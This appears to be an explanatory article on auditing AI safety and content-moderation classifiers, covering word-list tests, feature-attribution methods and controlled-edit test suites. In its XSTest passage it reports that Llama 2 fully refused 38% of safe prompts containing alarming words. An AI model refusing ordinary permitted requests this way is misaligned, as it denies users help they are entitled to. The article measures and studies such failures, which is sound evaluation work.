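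Reclaimed slurs are a harder case, because the correct decision depends on how the writer uses the word. Members of a group may use a slur for that group with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used 300 posts, 100 for each of three such slurs. At least five people from the affected community had judged each post, and about 59% counted as reclaimed. A word list has one entry for each slur, but neither "flag" nor "allow" is right for all 100 posts that contain it.

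The researchers tested eight systems, four of which were guard models or moderation services, and none agreed well with the community. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Over all three slurs, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the others, so an auditor could have predicted almost all of its decisions from the word alone.

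We still can't be sure that the slurs caused WildGuard's flags, because every post contains one and Chance and Chang didn't test versions without it. WildGuard might also flag other rude social media posts, since its developers built it for requests to chatbots. In addition, the annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, but the basic prompt didn't give the systems this information.

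ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, so Chance and Chang added a sentence stating that reclaimed language is allowed. On average, this lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The added sentence mostly made the model more lenient towards the slurs in general, and they found no improvement in its ability to tell the two uses apart.

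### Comparing whole comments

An auditor can also compare real comments about different groups instead of testing words from a list. Achara and Chhabra (2025) did this in *Watching the AI Watchdogs* with Perspective and services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai. They calculated the difference in the share of comments flagged between a majority and a minority group, and found the largest gaps for sexual orientation. But the share of comments that are actually toxic may also differ between groups, so a gap doesn't show that a group's name raises the score.

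Results for one attribute also didn't carry over to comments with two. For OpenAI's service, the gap between genders was 7.4 percentage points in comments that mention only gender and 3.5 points in comments that also mention ethnicity. The gap between ethnic groups rose from 5.1 points in comments that mention only ethnicity to 10.4 points in comments that mention both. Because the comments differ, these numbers don't prove an interaction, but they show that it is unsafe to predict the combined case from the separate ones.

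Achara and Chhabra also had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each comment. This changed the share of comments flagged by 20 to 32 percentage points for OpenAI, depending on the collection, and by 5 to 17 points for the other three services. The share of individual decisions that changed must be at least as large, since opposite changes cancel out in the overall rate.

In one example, all four services flagged a comment that a man "looks like a slob" and should get a haircut, but allowed the paraphrase in which he "looks unkempt". The paraphrase also changed "the guy" to "the man" and joined two sentences into one, so the example doesn't show that "slob" caused the flags. To test that, the auditor would have to replace only "slob". Some paraphrases softened the message itself. When the researchers checked 300 harmful comments by hand, they found that paraphrasing had made 35 of them harmless.

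### What word lists can measure

Despite these problems, word lists take little work to run and repeat. An auditor can run the same list after every update and see which decisions have changed, without collecting or labelling new texts. Auditors can also use lists to find strong trigger words, such as the slurs on Twitch, and, with suitable controls, differences between groups. When Hartmann and colleagues substituted terms for LGBTQIA+ people, the average score rose in every service, both in templates and in real posts.

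A list becomes much more informative if the auditor puts each word into many natural texts. The average effect of a word over n texts is

(1/n) Σ over i of [f(text i with the word) − f(text i with a neutral word)],

where f is 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. Suppose an auditor takes 500 harmless comments about a group of people and compares "Muslims" with "Canadians" in each. The classifier flags 60 comments only with "Muslims" and 10 only with "Canadians". The average effect is (60 − 10)/500, or 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 13 points.

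This average is meaningful even if the word interacts strongly with its surroundings, because it describes a particular population of texts. It may differ for another population, just as Zhang and colleagues got two different word rankings from different sets of prompts. The auditor should therefore draw texts at random from the setting where people will use the classifier.

The 60 and the 10 are more informative than the average. As in the earlier example of "kill" and "shoot", an additive score can't produce changes in both directions. So if all the flags come from the same category and the same classifier, the words must interact with the rest of the comment. Controlled edits can then show which words are responsible.

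The threshold affects these results too. When Achara and Chhabra raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, the differences between groups became smaller for Perspective and larger for Google. A long list also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 200 words that have no average effect at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will appear to raise or lower the score by chance.

### How to word the claim

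"The service is biased against the word 'Muslims'" says more than a list audit can establish. With the invented figures above, an auditor could write:

In November 2026, we tested 40 names of religious, ethnic and national groups on version 3 of the service, at its default threshold. We randomly selected 500 harmless comments that mention such a group from one news forum, and replaced the group's name in each comment with each of the 40 names. The flag rate was 10 percentage points higher with "Muslims" than with "Canadians" (95% confidence interval, 7 to 13). Sixty comments were flagged only with "Muslims" and 10 only with "Canadians", so the word's effect depends on the comment. Our result applies to harmless comments from this forum, and a user can't determine from it whether the word caused the flag on a particular message. We didn't test combinations of names, and a name that changed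 no decisions in our test may still contribute to a flag in other texts.

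## What attribution scores show about single words and groups of words

Someone whose comment is flagged wants to know which words were responsible, and they can't learn that from flag rates for 500 other comments. Attribution methods divide the classifier's score for a single text among its words. Whether these scores help the writer depends on how the method treats interactions between words.

### Four ways to score a word

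Suppose an invented classifier gives a carrier text 10 points, the text with "kill" 30, the text with "neighbour" 15, and the text with both words 80. Alone, "kill" adds 20 points and "neighbour" adds 5. Together they add 70, of which 45 come from their interaction.

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time and records how far the score falls. Removing only "kill" lowers the score from 80 to 15, so "kill" gets 65 points. Removing only "neighbour" lowers it to 30, so "neighbour" gets 50. These add up to 115 instead of the 70 points the two words contribute together, because each figure includes the whole interaction.

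LIME masks random selections of words and queries the classifier with each version. It then fits an additive formula to the scores, giving each word a fixed number of points. Kang and colleagues explain that versions close to the original count more in this fit, and that a penalty limits how many words get non-zero points. Suppose the full text has a weight of 4, each version with one word missing has a weight of 2, and the version with neither word has a weight of 1. Without the penalty, "kill" then gets (2 × 65 + 20) / 3 = 50 points and "neighbour" gets (2 × 50 + 5) / 3 = 35.

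SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the calculation as a random process. Add the words one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change it causes:

φ(A) = average over all orders of [v(words before A, plus A) − v(words before A)].

Here v is the score of the text with only those words present. "Kill" adds 20 points if it comes first and 65 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 42.5. "Neighbour" adds 5 or 50, which gives 27.5. The two values add up to 70, and each includes half of the interaction between the words.

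Exact Shapley values require the score of every possible selection of words, so testers usually estimate them from a sample of selections. KernelSHAP, a common way to do this, fits an additive formula as LIME does, but gives the most weight to versions of the text that keep very few words or almost all of them. Under the formula that Tsai and colleagues give, a version of a ten-word text that keeps one word gets 70 times the weight of a version that keeps five.

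Integrated gradients works on the numbers that represent the text inside the network. It starts from a baseline, such as all zeros, and moves towards the real text in small steps. At every step it calculates the gradient, which is how fast the score would change if one of the numbers changed slightly. The attribution for number j is

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × average of the gradient for j along the path,

where xⱼ is its value in the real text and bⱼ its value in the baseline. Adding up the numbers that belong to a word gives that word's attribution.

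Suppose the score were 10 + 20a + 5b + 45ab, where a stands for "kill" and b for "neighbour", and both rise from 0 to 1 together. The gradient for a is 20 + 45b, which averages 42.5, the same as the Shapley value. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the two match for all formulas of this type. A real network doesn't follow such a formula between 0 and 1, so the two methods can give different results.

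Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP need only the classifier's output, so Hartmann and colleagues could use SHAP on commercial services. These methods also work when the classifier returns only a decision, if the tester counts a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. Leave-one-out requires the fewest queries, n + 1 for n words. Integrated gradients needs the network's weights, so a tester can use it on a downloaded guard model but not on OpenAI's moderation service.

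Guard models that reason in words before they answer may judge the same text differently on a second run. When this happens, the Shapley values no longer have to add up to the total. According to *llmSHAP* (2025), a tester can restore this property by storing the first answer for each masked version of the text and reusing it, but this makes the model look less random than it is. Averaging repeated answers reduces the noise but does not guarantee that the values add up.

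### Why "each word contributed half" is ambiguous

Suppose a classifier flags a text that contains two suspicious words, A and B, and doesn't flag it without them. Either the classifier needs both words or one is enough. For two words, the Shapley value of A is

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(B)].

If both words are needed, v(both) is 1 and the other three scores are 0, so the formula gives A ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. If either word is enough, v(A), v(B) and v(both) are 1, and the formula gives A ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. By the same calculation, B also gets ½ in each case.

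A user who learns that two words each contributed half to a flag can't tell from this whether deleting one would lift it. Deleting either word works if the classifier flags the text only when both are present, but the user has to delete both if either word alone triggers the flag.

Any attribution method that gives interchangeable words equal shares, and whose shares add up to the total, can't show whether the classifier needs all of those words or only one. If two interchangeable words together take the decision from 0 to 1, each gets ½ in both cases. With ten words, each gets 1/10. Yet if the classifier needs all ten, the user can reverse the decision by deleting any one of them, while if it needs only one, the user must delete all ten. More computing power won't solve this problem, and neither will a cleverer way of dividing the score that still meets those two conditions.

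Methods whose shares don't have to add up can give different answers:

| Method | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| LIME, with the weights used above | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0.33 and 0.33 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, for the formulas ab and a + b − ab | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Leave-one-out correctly predicts what happens if the user deletes one word. But when either word alone is enough to trigger the flag, it scores both zero, and a user might conclude that neither contributed. LIME's scores differ between the rules, but they also depend on how it weights the altered versions of the text. The more weight it gives to versions close to the original, the more its scores resemble leave-one-out's.

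For two words, a tester can calculate the interaction contrast by adding their leave-one-out scores and subtracting their total effect. This gives 1 + 1 − 1 = +1 if both words are needed and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if either is enough. In longer texts, the same calculation mixes interactions between pairs of words with those among larger groups.

### Two explanations of one toxicity classifier

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) compared SHAP and integrated gradients on a classifier for toxic comments. They trained RoBERTa on 20,000 news-site comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested it on another 4,000. It classified 94% of the test comments correctly. But only 316 of them were toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been correct on 92%. Their classifier caught 196 of the toxic comments, missed 120 and wrongly flagged 118 non-toxic ones.

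For individual comments that the classifier was confident about, SHAP usually gave most of the credit to a few explicit words, such as insults. In some wrongly flagged comments, it singled out one swear word or political term. Integrated gradients spread the credit more widely. In a harmless comment that the classifier correctly allowed, the highest values went to "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165), and even "http" got 0.087.

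Dhara and Sheth infer that the classifier closely follows explicit words, and that integrated gradients picks up more of the context. The scores alone don't support either conclusion. A swear word's Shapley value includes half of its interaction with every other word, so the value may be high even if the word has no effect by itself. An additive classifier that gives every word a small weight would also produce widely spread attributions, even though it doesn't use context.

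The comparison rests on selected examples, and Dhara and Sheth didn't measure whether the attributions were faithful to the classifier.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several researchers have proved more general limits. The best known result, from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), concerns methods that are complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats each input separately whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input.

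The theorem is about small changes to an input, for example whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the output. It makes two assumptions:

1. The input can vary continuously within an interval around its current value, and part of the baseline lies outside the interval in question.
2. The family of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in any way the tester is asking about inside the interval and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

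Under these assumptions, consider any test that uses only the attributions to choose between two possible behaviours near the current value. Its sensitivity is the chance that it detects a behaviour that is present, and its specificity the chance that it rules out one that is absent, each in the worst case over all the models. The theorem states that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin already achieves 1, with 0.5 for each.

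For example, suppose two models each take a single input, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the current value, and keeps rising after that. The second model's output also starts at 0, but rises to 2 halfway along, then falls to 1 at the current value and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 in both cases, even though a slightly higher input would raise the first output and lower the second.

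The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the family, but it doesn't prove that SHAP is useless for a particular classifier. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets of tables or images, then tested how well attribution scores predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients could do better on simple tables, but no method did on images. None of the datasets contained text.

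The theorem does not cover deleting a word. It assumes that an input can vary within an interval around its current value and that the change stops short of the baseline, but a word is either present or absent, and deleting it takes it all the way to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their results to extend to inputs with a limited number of possible values, provided there are more than a few. The theorem does cover small changes to the numbers that represent a word inside the network, but users cannot make such changes. The proof with two words needs neither assumption, so it is the more relevant limit for someone deciding which word to delete.

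*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose "kill" and "murder" usually occur in the same training texts. One version of a classifier may rely more on "kill", and an equally accurate version more on "murder". A ranking that stays the same for both versions is wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two words unranked. An auditor who publishes a list of a service's most influential words should therefore expect the order to change after an update, even if the service performs just as well.

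Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a comment would still be flagged without a particular word can remove the word and submit the comment again.

### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Another solution is to give groups of words their own scores. Kang and colleagues point out that in "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score only single words give "never" and "fails" positive values. Each word gets half of the strong positive interaction between them. A reader could conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as a positive word.

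The Shapley–Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, scores groups of words up to a size the tester chooses. If the limit is two, a single word's score is its effect in the bare carrier text. A pair's score is its interaction contrast, measured with all the words that come before both members in a random ordering already in place, and averaged over such orderings. Faith-Shap, from Tsai and colleagues, instead chooses the scores that best predict the classifier's output across all masked versions, using the same weights as KernelSHAP. These scores must exactly match the classifier's output for the full text and for the text with none of the words.

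With only two words, both methods give the same results:

| Rule | Shapley values of A and B | Group scores for A, B and the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | ½, ½ | 0, 0, +1 |
| Either word enough | ½, ½ | 1, 1, −1 |
| B ("process") cancels A ("kill") | ½, −½ | 1, 0, −1 |

The scores for single words and the pair now distinguish all three rules because they contain the same information as the four original results. These scores are the terms of the Möbius transform.

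In longer texts, the size limit forces each method to put larger interactions somewhere else. Here are the scores for three interchangeable words when the limit is two:

| Rule | Shapley–Taylor: each word | Shapley–Taylor: each pair | Faith-Shap: each word | Faith-Shap: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three words needed | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Any one word enough | 1 | −2/3 | 5/6 | −1/2 |

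If the classifier flags a text only when all three words are present, no pair has any effect without the third word, yet both methods give every pair a positive score. Faith-Shap also gives each word −1/6, although adding a word never makes the text look safer. These negative values offset the positive pair scores and improve the fit. Readers will misunderstand the classifier if they take each score as the effect of its word or pair.

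Tsai and colleagues object that the Shapley–Taylor index leaves out most of the evidence about single words. In their example, a game with 11 players, each player can stand for a word. The score is 0 with fewer than two words. Otherwise each word adds 1 and each pair subtracts 0.1. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every word 0 and every pair +0.1, as if the words reinforced each other. Faith-Shap gives every word 0.95 and every pair −0.091, close to the rule's 1 and −0.1.

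Group scores can still reveal patterns that single-word scores miss. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested their index on a network that judges whether film reviews are favourable, using a hundred reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", the interaction that captures the negation accounted for 78% of the total change in score. In a review that began "A crisp psychological drama", "A" and "crisp" had a large interaction. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute it to the position of "crisp" at the start of the review, which has little to do with what the two words mean together.

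Calculating all the scores exactly requires running the model on every masked version of a text, so Dhamdhere and colleagues used integrated gradients to pick a few influential words and looked for interactions only among those. This shortcut may leave out a word that raises the model's output alongside some words and lowers it alongside others, because the word's total attribution can be close to zero.

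### Finding interactions in long texts with SPEX

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, for texts of up to about a thousand words. It relies on sparsity, which means that only a few of the possible interactions are large. SPEX represents them with a Fourier transform. For two words, the transform's term for the pair is a quarter of the interaction contrast. The method works like this:

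1. SPEX chooses which words to mask in each version of the text. The choice follows an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communication for repairing damaged messages.
2. It queries the classifier with every version and records the logits.
3. It transforms the logits in batches. The pattern of masks sorts all possible interactions into 256 bins for each batch, and the result for a bin is the sum of the interactions in it. If few interactions are large, many bins contain only one large interaction.
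4. It identifies the words in that interaction. To do this, it compares batches in which the masks for certain words are reversed. Reversing the mask for "kill" alone changes the sign of the interaction between "kill" and "neighbour", while reversing both masks doesn't. The pattern of sign changes over several batches reveals the words.
5. It subtracts the interactions it has found, which may expose others in the same bins, and repeats the search.
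6. It adds up the interactions to predict the logits of 10,000 new, randomly masked versions, and compares the predictions with the classifier's real output.

R² measures fit. It is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared differences from the average logit. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and DistilBERT, a small language model trained to judge them. The table shows the average R² on unseen masks:

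| Words in the review | Queries per review | Interactions found | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 16,000–22,000 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 22,000–28,000 | 150 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 31,000–35,000 | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 512–1,013 | 39,000–43,000 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.61 | −4.78 |

The comparison with LIME is more informative than the one with SHAP. LIME's formula is additive, so SPEX's lead over it suggests that interactions matter for the scores. SHAP does badly partly because its values have to add up to the score of the full text but don't have to predict the scores of texts with half the words missing. SPEX's lead over LIME also depends on the task. When a chatbot answered questions about passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX reached only 0.48, compared with 0.43 for LIME.

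For short texts, a tester can use the simpler method of submitting every masked version and calculating every interaction exactly. A 14-word text has 16,384 masked versions. For a thousand-word text, SPEX's 43,000 queries would take about half an hour at the rate limit for OpenAI's moderation service and 12 hours at Perspective's.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a reasoning mistake in a modified version of the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle. In their version, the trolley was already heading away from the five people on the track, but Llama 3.2 3B, a small chatbot, answered correctly in only 11.8% of trials. SPEX linked part of the error to the last sentence, about not having stretched before pulling the lever, and found an interaction among the words "you haven't yet". Deleting that sentence raised the share of correct answers to 20.8%. This is stronger evidence than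 the attribution alone, because the researchers changed the text and observed the result.

### Fewer queries with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries for a single text are too many for large models. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same R² with about a tenth as many. For a text of 100 words, it needs roughly 2,000 queries instead of 20,000, which takes 80 seconds instead of 13 minutes at OpenAI's rate limit.

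In one study, large interactions were usually hierarchical. If "kill", "my" and "neighbour" interact strongly as a group, smaller groups of the same words usually do too. The researchers took 20 samples from each of two tasks, film reviews and image captions, and removed one word from each of the groups with the largest interactions. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among those with the largest interactions.

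ProxySPEX uses this pattern as follows:

1. It masks random selections of words and queries the classifier.
2. It trains a set of small decision trees to predict the scores, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A tree might ask whether "kill" is present and then, if it is, whether "neighbour" is. Such trees learn hierarchical interactions easily.
3. It calculates the Fourier terms directly from the trees, which takes no further queries, and keeps only the largest. About 200 were enough in the experiments.
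4. If this improves the fit, it recalculates the size of these terms from the original scores.
5. It checks the predictions on 1,000 unseen masks.

On texts and images with up to 512 parts, the fit was about 15% to 25% better than that of an additive formula. Removing the words that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those selected with the additive formula. With the same number of queries, SPEX beat the additive formula only on film reviews.

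The trees do worse if the interactions aren't hierarchical. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial score made of ten random five-part interactions and no smaller ones. The simplest non-hierarchical classifier flags either of two words alone but not the two together. Its Fourier terms for the single words are zero, and only the term for the pair is large.

### What a good fit leaves open

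Neither set of experiments included a safety classifier, so the figures give only a rough idea of how well the methods would explain a moderation decision. The closest case is DistilBERT, which, like a safety classifier, produces a logit for a category of text.

SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse, but Qin and colleagues' results suggest that they usually are sparse. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also suggests this, since it found that the vast majority of interactions in language models were close to zero. Discarding small interactions also has a limited effect on single-word scores. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves that if the simplified formula stays close to the original on average, its SHAP values stay close to the original values too.

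But an average over random masks is weak evidence about the original text. If each word of a 200-word comment has a 50% chance of being masked, nearly all the test versions keep between 80 and 120 words. Versions missing only one or two words almost never occur, even though those are the edits a user would try. A formula may therefore have a high R² and still be wrong about whether deleting one word would remove the flag.

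Random masks also make large combinations hard to detect. If a flag depends on five particular words, only one random version in 32 contains them all. If it depends on ten, the share is one in 1,024, and a sample of 2,000 will contain about two such versions. Searches for a minimal triggering set, meaning the fewest words that still cause the flag, avoid this problem by starting from the flagged text.

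The masked texts are another source of error. In both studies, the researchers replaced missing words with the unknown-word token, so a typical test version was half placeholders. The placeholder bias that Sridhar and colleagues studied can then look like an interaction between unrelated words.

Checking the fit on unseen masks won't reveal whether the placeholders caused an interaction, because the new versions contain the same placeholders. A high R² shows that the formula predicts the classifier's response to masked text. To find out whether the largest interactions also exist in ordinary writing, a tester can repeat the comparison with natural replacements for the words.

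### A classifier built to be taken apart

Developers can build a classifier whose score is a sum from the start, instead of explaining a finished one. Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Decoding the Rule Book*, using the Partial Attention Transformer (PAT) to study how Reddit moderators decide which comments to remove. They trained a separate model for each of 97 communities on comments that moderators had removed or kept.

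During training, PAT cuts a random span out of each comment and leaves a placeholder. "You asked a stupid question" becomes "stupid" and "You asked a [MASK] question". A BERT model processes the two parts separately and gives each a logit, and the sum of these logits determines the prediction. Words can therefore interact only with other words in the same part.

After training, PAT can score any expression by itself. "Trump" scored 0.58 in the politics community, 0.93 in the history community and 1.00, after rounding, in the games community. These scores are higher than the probability that moderators will remove a comment containing the word, because half of the training comments had been removed, compared with about 5% of comments on Reddit. After correcting for this difference, a score of 0.58 corresponds to a probability of about 7%.

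Kim and colleagues compared PAT with an ordinary BERT classifier that reads the whole comment:

| Classifier | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT, whole comment | 0.81 |
| PAT, comment in two parts | 0.80 |
| PAT, average over three-word windows | 0.69 |

Forcing the score to be a sum of two parts barely reduced performance, but one part is often long enough to contain most of the words that need to interact. The result with three-word windows better indicates how much short expressions can predict alone. Some of the drop to 0.69 probably comes from losing longer combinations. Averaging may also contribute, because a single insult has little effect on the average of dozens of harmless windows.

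In 12 communities, the word "mod", for moderator, scored above 0.9. Kim and colleagues suspected that the classifiers reacted to any mention of moderators, so they had chatbots write 50 comments that used the word without criticizing anyone. Of 60 classifiers, 16 flagged all 50 comments. In some communities, moderators had removed nearly every comment in the data that mentioned a "mod", so the classifiers may have learned to flag the word from those removals. The researchers also considered that the classifiers might have flagged the artificial comments because they sounded unnatural. Submitting the same comments with "mod" replaced by "member" would have helped separate the two explanations.

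## Controlled edits that measure interactions

A counterfactual pair is two texts that differ in one controlled respect, such as a comment and a copy that replaces "mod" with "member". The tester submits both to see whether the classifier's decision changes.

Suppose a classifier flags a photographer's message, "We'll shoot the school on Friday", but allows "We'll film the school on Friday". Only the verb changed, so "shoot" made the difference here. Unlike an attribution score, this result doesn't depend on a rule for dividing credit among words.

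But the pair tests only one text. If the classifier allows "We'll shoot the studio on Friday", then "shoot" had an effect only together with "school". If it flags that message too, "shoot" may be enough by itself. The original pair gives the same results in both cases, so the tester needs more versions of this message, as well as other messages.

### HateCheck and XSTest

Earlier test suites contain many such pairs. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 3,728 short texts for testing hate speech classifiers, most of them made from templates. It has 29 tests, 18 with hateful texts and 11 with harmless ones. Each harmless text is a slightly edited version of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants".

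The table shows how often two commercial services made the right decision in some of these tests:

| Type of text | Right decision | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Flag | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Praise of a group | Allow | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | Allow | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Criticism that quotes a hateful statement | Allow | 15.6% | 79.8% |
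| Abuse of objects, such as cauliflower | Allow | 95.4% | 100.0% |

SiftNinja would look excellent on a suite of only harmless texts, but it also allowed most of the hateful ones. Perspective distinguished hatred of people from hatred of vegetables, but it flagged nearly all the texts that negated a hateful statement. The negation may still have lowered Perspective's score without changing the decision.

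These results are from 2020, but newer models still make some of the same errors. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that Llama 3, when instructed to classify hate speech, misjudged 94% of the HateCheck texts that quote hate speech to criticize it. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages, and *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia.

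*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applies controlled edits to chatbots. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming vocabulary and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process" with "kill a person". With Meta's original instructions, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. A Mistral model refused fewer than 1%, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts.

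Developers also use XSTest to evaluate guard models. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), the best guard reached an F1 of 92.91 on XSTest. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) presents a successor with 580 prompts, each marked with the words that may cause a refusal.

These pairs show whether a classifier can separate similar texts, but they don't measure interactions. To measure how "kill" and "person" interact, a tester would also need versions with a neutral verb, such as "call a person" and "stop a Python process". XSTest also avoids repeating words within a category, which makes it more varied but leaves too few examples to estimate any one word's average effect.

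### Four versions of every text

The two-by-two test supplies the missing versions. The tester chooses two words and a neutral stand-in for each, then puts all four combinations into many carrier texts. In this invented example, the carriers are 200 messages from a photographers' forum:

| Words | Example | Messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | "We'll film the studio on Friday" | 4 (2%) |
| "Shoot" only | "We'll shoot the studio on Friday" | 10 (5%) |
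| "School" only | "We'll film the school on Friday" | 12 (6%) |
| Both | "We'll shoot the school on Friday" | 122 (61%) |

The interaction contrast is 61 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 52 percentage points. "Shoot" adds 3 points in messages about a studio and 55 in messages about a school. A tester who used message pairs about only one of these settings would therefore conclude that the word has either almost no effect or a strong one.

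Some publications divide the contrast by a constant, so readers have to check the formula before comparing results. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trials that test two treatments at once, uses half the contrast, which would be 26 here. It also defines a main effect as the average of a treatment's effects with and without the other treatment. For "shoot" this is (3 + 55)/2 = 29 points, which is not the word's effect in either kind of message.

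*PRISM* (2026) applies the test, dividing the result by four, to language models that grade texts. It instructs them to give more or less weight to two properties at a time. Across all 15 pairs of six properties, the typical interaction was about a third as large as the typical main effect. *PRISM* can't determine whether the instructions interacted inside the model or only when the model converted weights into a score. Testers who see only decisions have the same problem, because two additive effects can together push a text over the threshold.

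By a rough calculation, such adding up would produce a flag rate of about 13%, far below 61%. The calculation assumes that the logits of the 200 messages follow a bell curve, so a flag rate of 2% puts the threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the average. "Shoot" reduces this distance to 1.64 and "school" reduces it to 1.55, so with an additive score both together should reduce it to 1.14, which corresponds to the 13%. An additive score could still produce 61% if more than half of the messages were bunched just below the threshold. A tester who receives scores can avoid assuming a bell curve by calculating the contrast on the logits.

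### How precise is the result?

If the four flag rates came from separate samples of 200 messages, the standard error of the contrast would be

√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.94 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 200] ≈ 0.043.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±8 points, from 44 to 60. But all four rates come from the same messages. An alarming message may get flagged in every version, so the four results aren't independent.

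To take account of this, the tester calculates a contrast for every message and then averages. Suppose the flags were distributed like this:

| Versions flagged | Messages | Contrast in each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 0 |
| Only the one with both words | 104 | 1 |
| "Shoot" only, and both | 6 | 0 |
| "School" only, and both | 8 | 0 |
| All four | 4 | 0 |

The average is still 104/200, or 52 points. The standard deviation of the individual contrasts is 0.50, so the interval is 1.96 × 0.50/√200, or about ±7 points. Pairing narrows the interval here because messages flagged with one word are also flagged with both, but it doesn't always do so. If the classifier flagged single-word versions mainly in messages it allowed with both words, the same four rates could give an interval of ±11 points.

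Unlike the flag rates, the second table shows that in six messages "shoot" alone drew a flag and "school" alone didn't, while in eight the reverse happened. As with "kill" and "shoot" earlier, this reversal rules out an additive score but doesn't establish that the two words interact with each other.

Messages made from the same template are also less informative than unrelated ones. If the 200 messages came from 20 templates with ten variants each, and the contrasts within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the interval would widen from ±7 to about ±16.

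Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *SameFact* by resampling. They tested AI agents, language models that carry out tasks, on 300 pairs of situations, where the two situations in each pair differ in one safety-relevant fact. To calculate the intervals, they drew 100,000 new samples from the 300 pairs, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the result for each sample. They then repeated the analysis, drawing whole groups of pairs made from related templates instead of individual pairs. An auditor can resample carrier texts in the same way, keeping the four versions of each text together.

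### Images and requests

The two-by-two test can also vary things other than two words. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests guards that judge images and requests together, using quartets that pair each of two images with each of two requests.

One example combines two close-ups of a lifting sling, only one of which shows damage, with two requests. One request is about lifting a load, and the other is about using the sling in a lesson without a load. Human reviewers labelled each combination 1 if the image and request together create a risk, and 0 if they don't. Only the damaged sling with the lifting request gets a 1, so the contrast is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

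This contrast describes the correct labels. It sets the interaction that a good guard should have, and the researchers then calculate the same contrast from the guard's own labels. They had 120 usable quartets, half with a correct contrast of zero and half with some other value. These are the results for JudiAct, a guard they trained for the task:

| JudiAct's result | Correct contrast is zero (60 quartets) | Correct contrast is not zero (60 quartets) |
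|---|---|---|
| Contrast right | 50 | 22 |
| All four risk labels right | 20 | 19 |

JudiAct got the contrast right in 72 of the 120 quartets, or 60% (95% confidence interval, 51% to 68%). It was right in only 22 of the 60 quartets that should have shown an interaction, compared with 50 of the 60 that should not. The 50 correct contrasts are weak evidence of accuracy, because a guard that gives all four combinations the same label always has a contrast of zero, even if the label is wrong. In 30 of those 50 quartets, at least one label was wrong.

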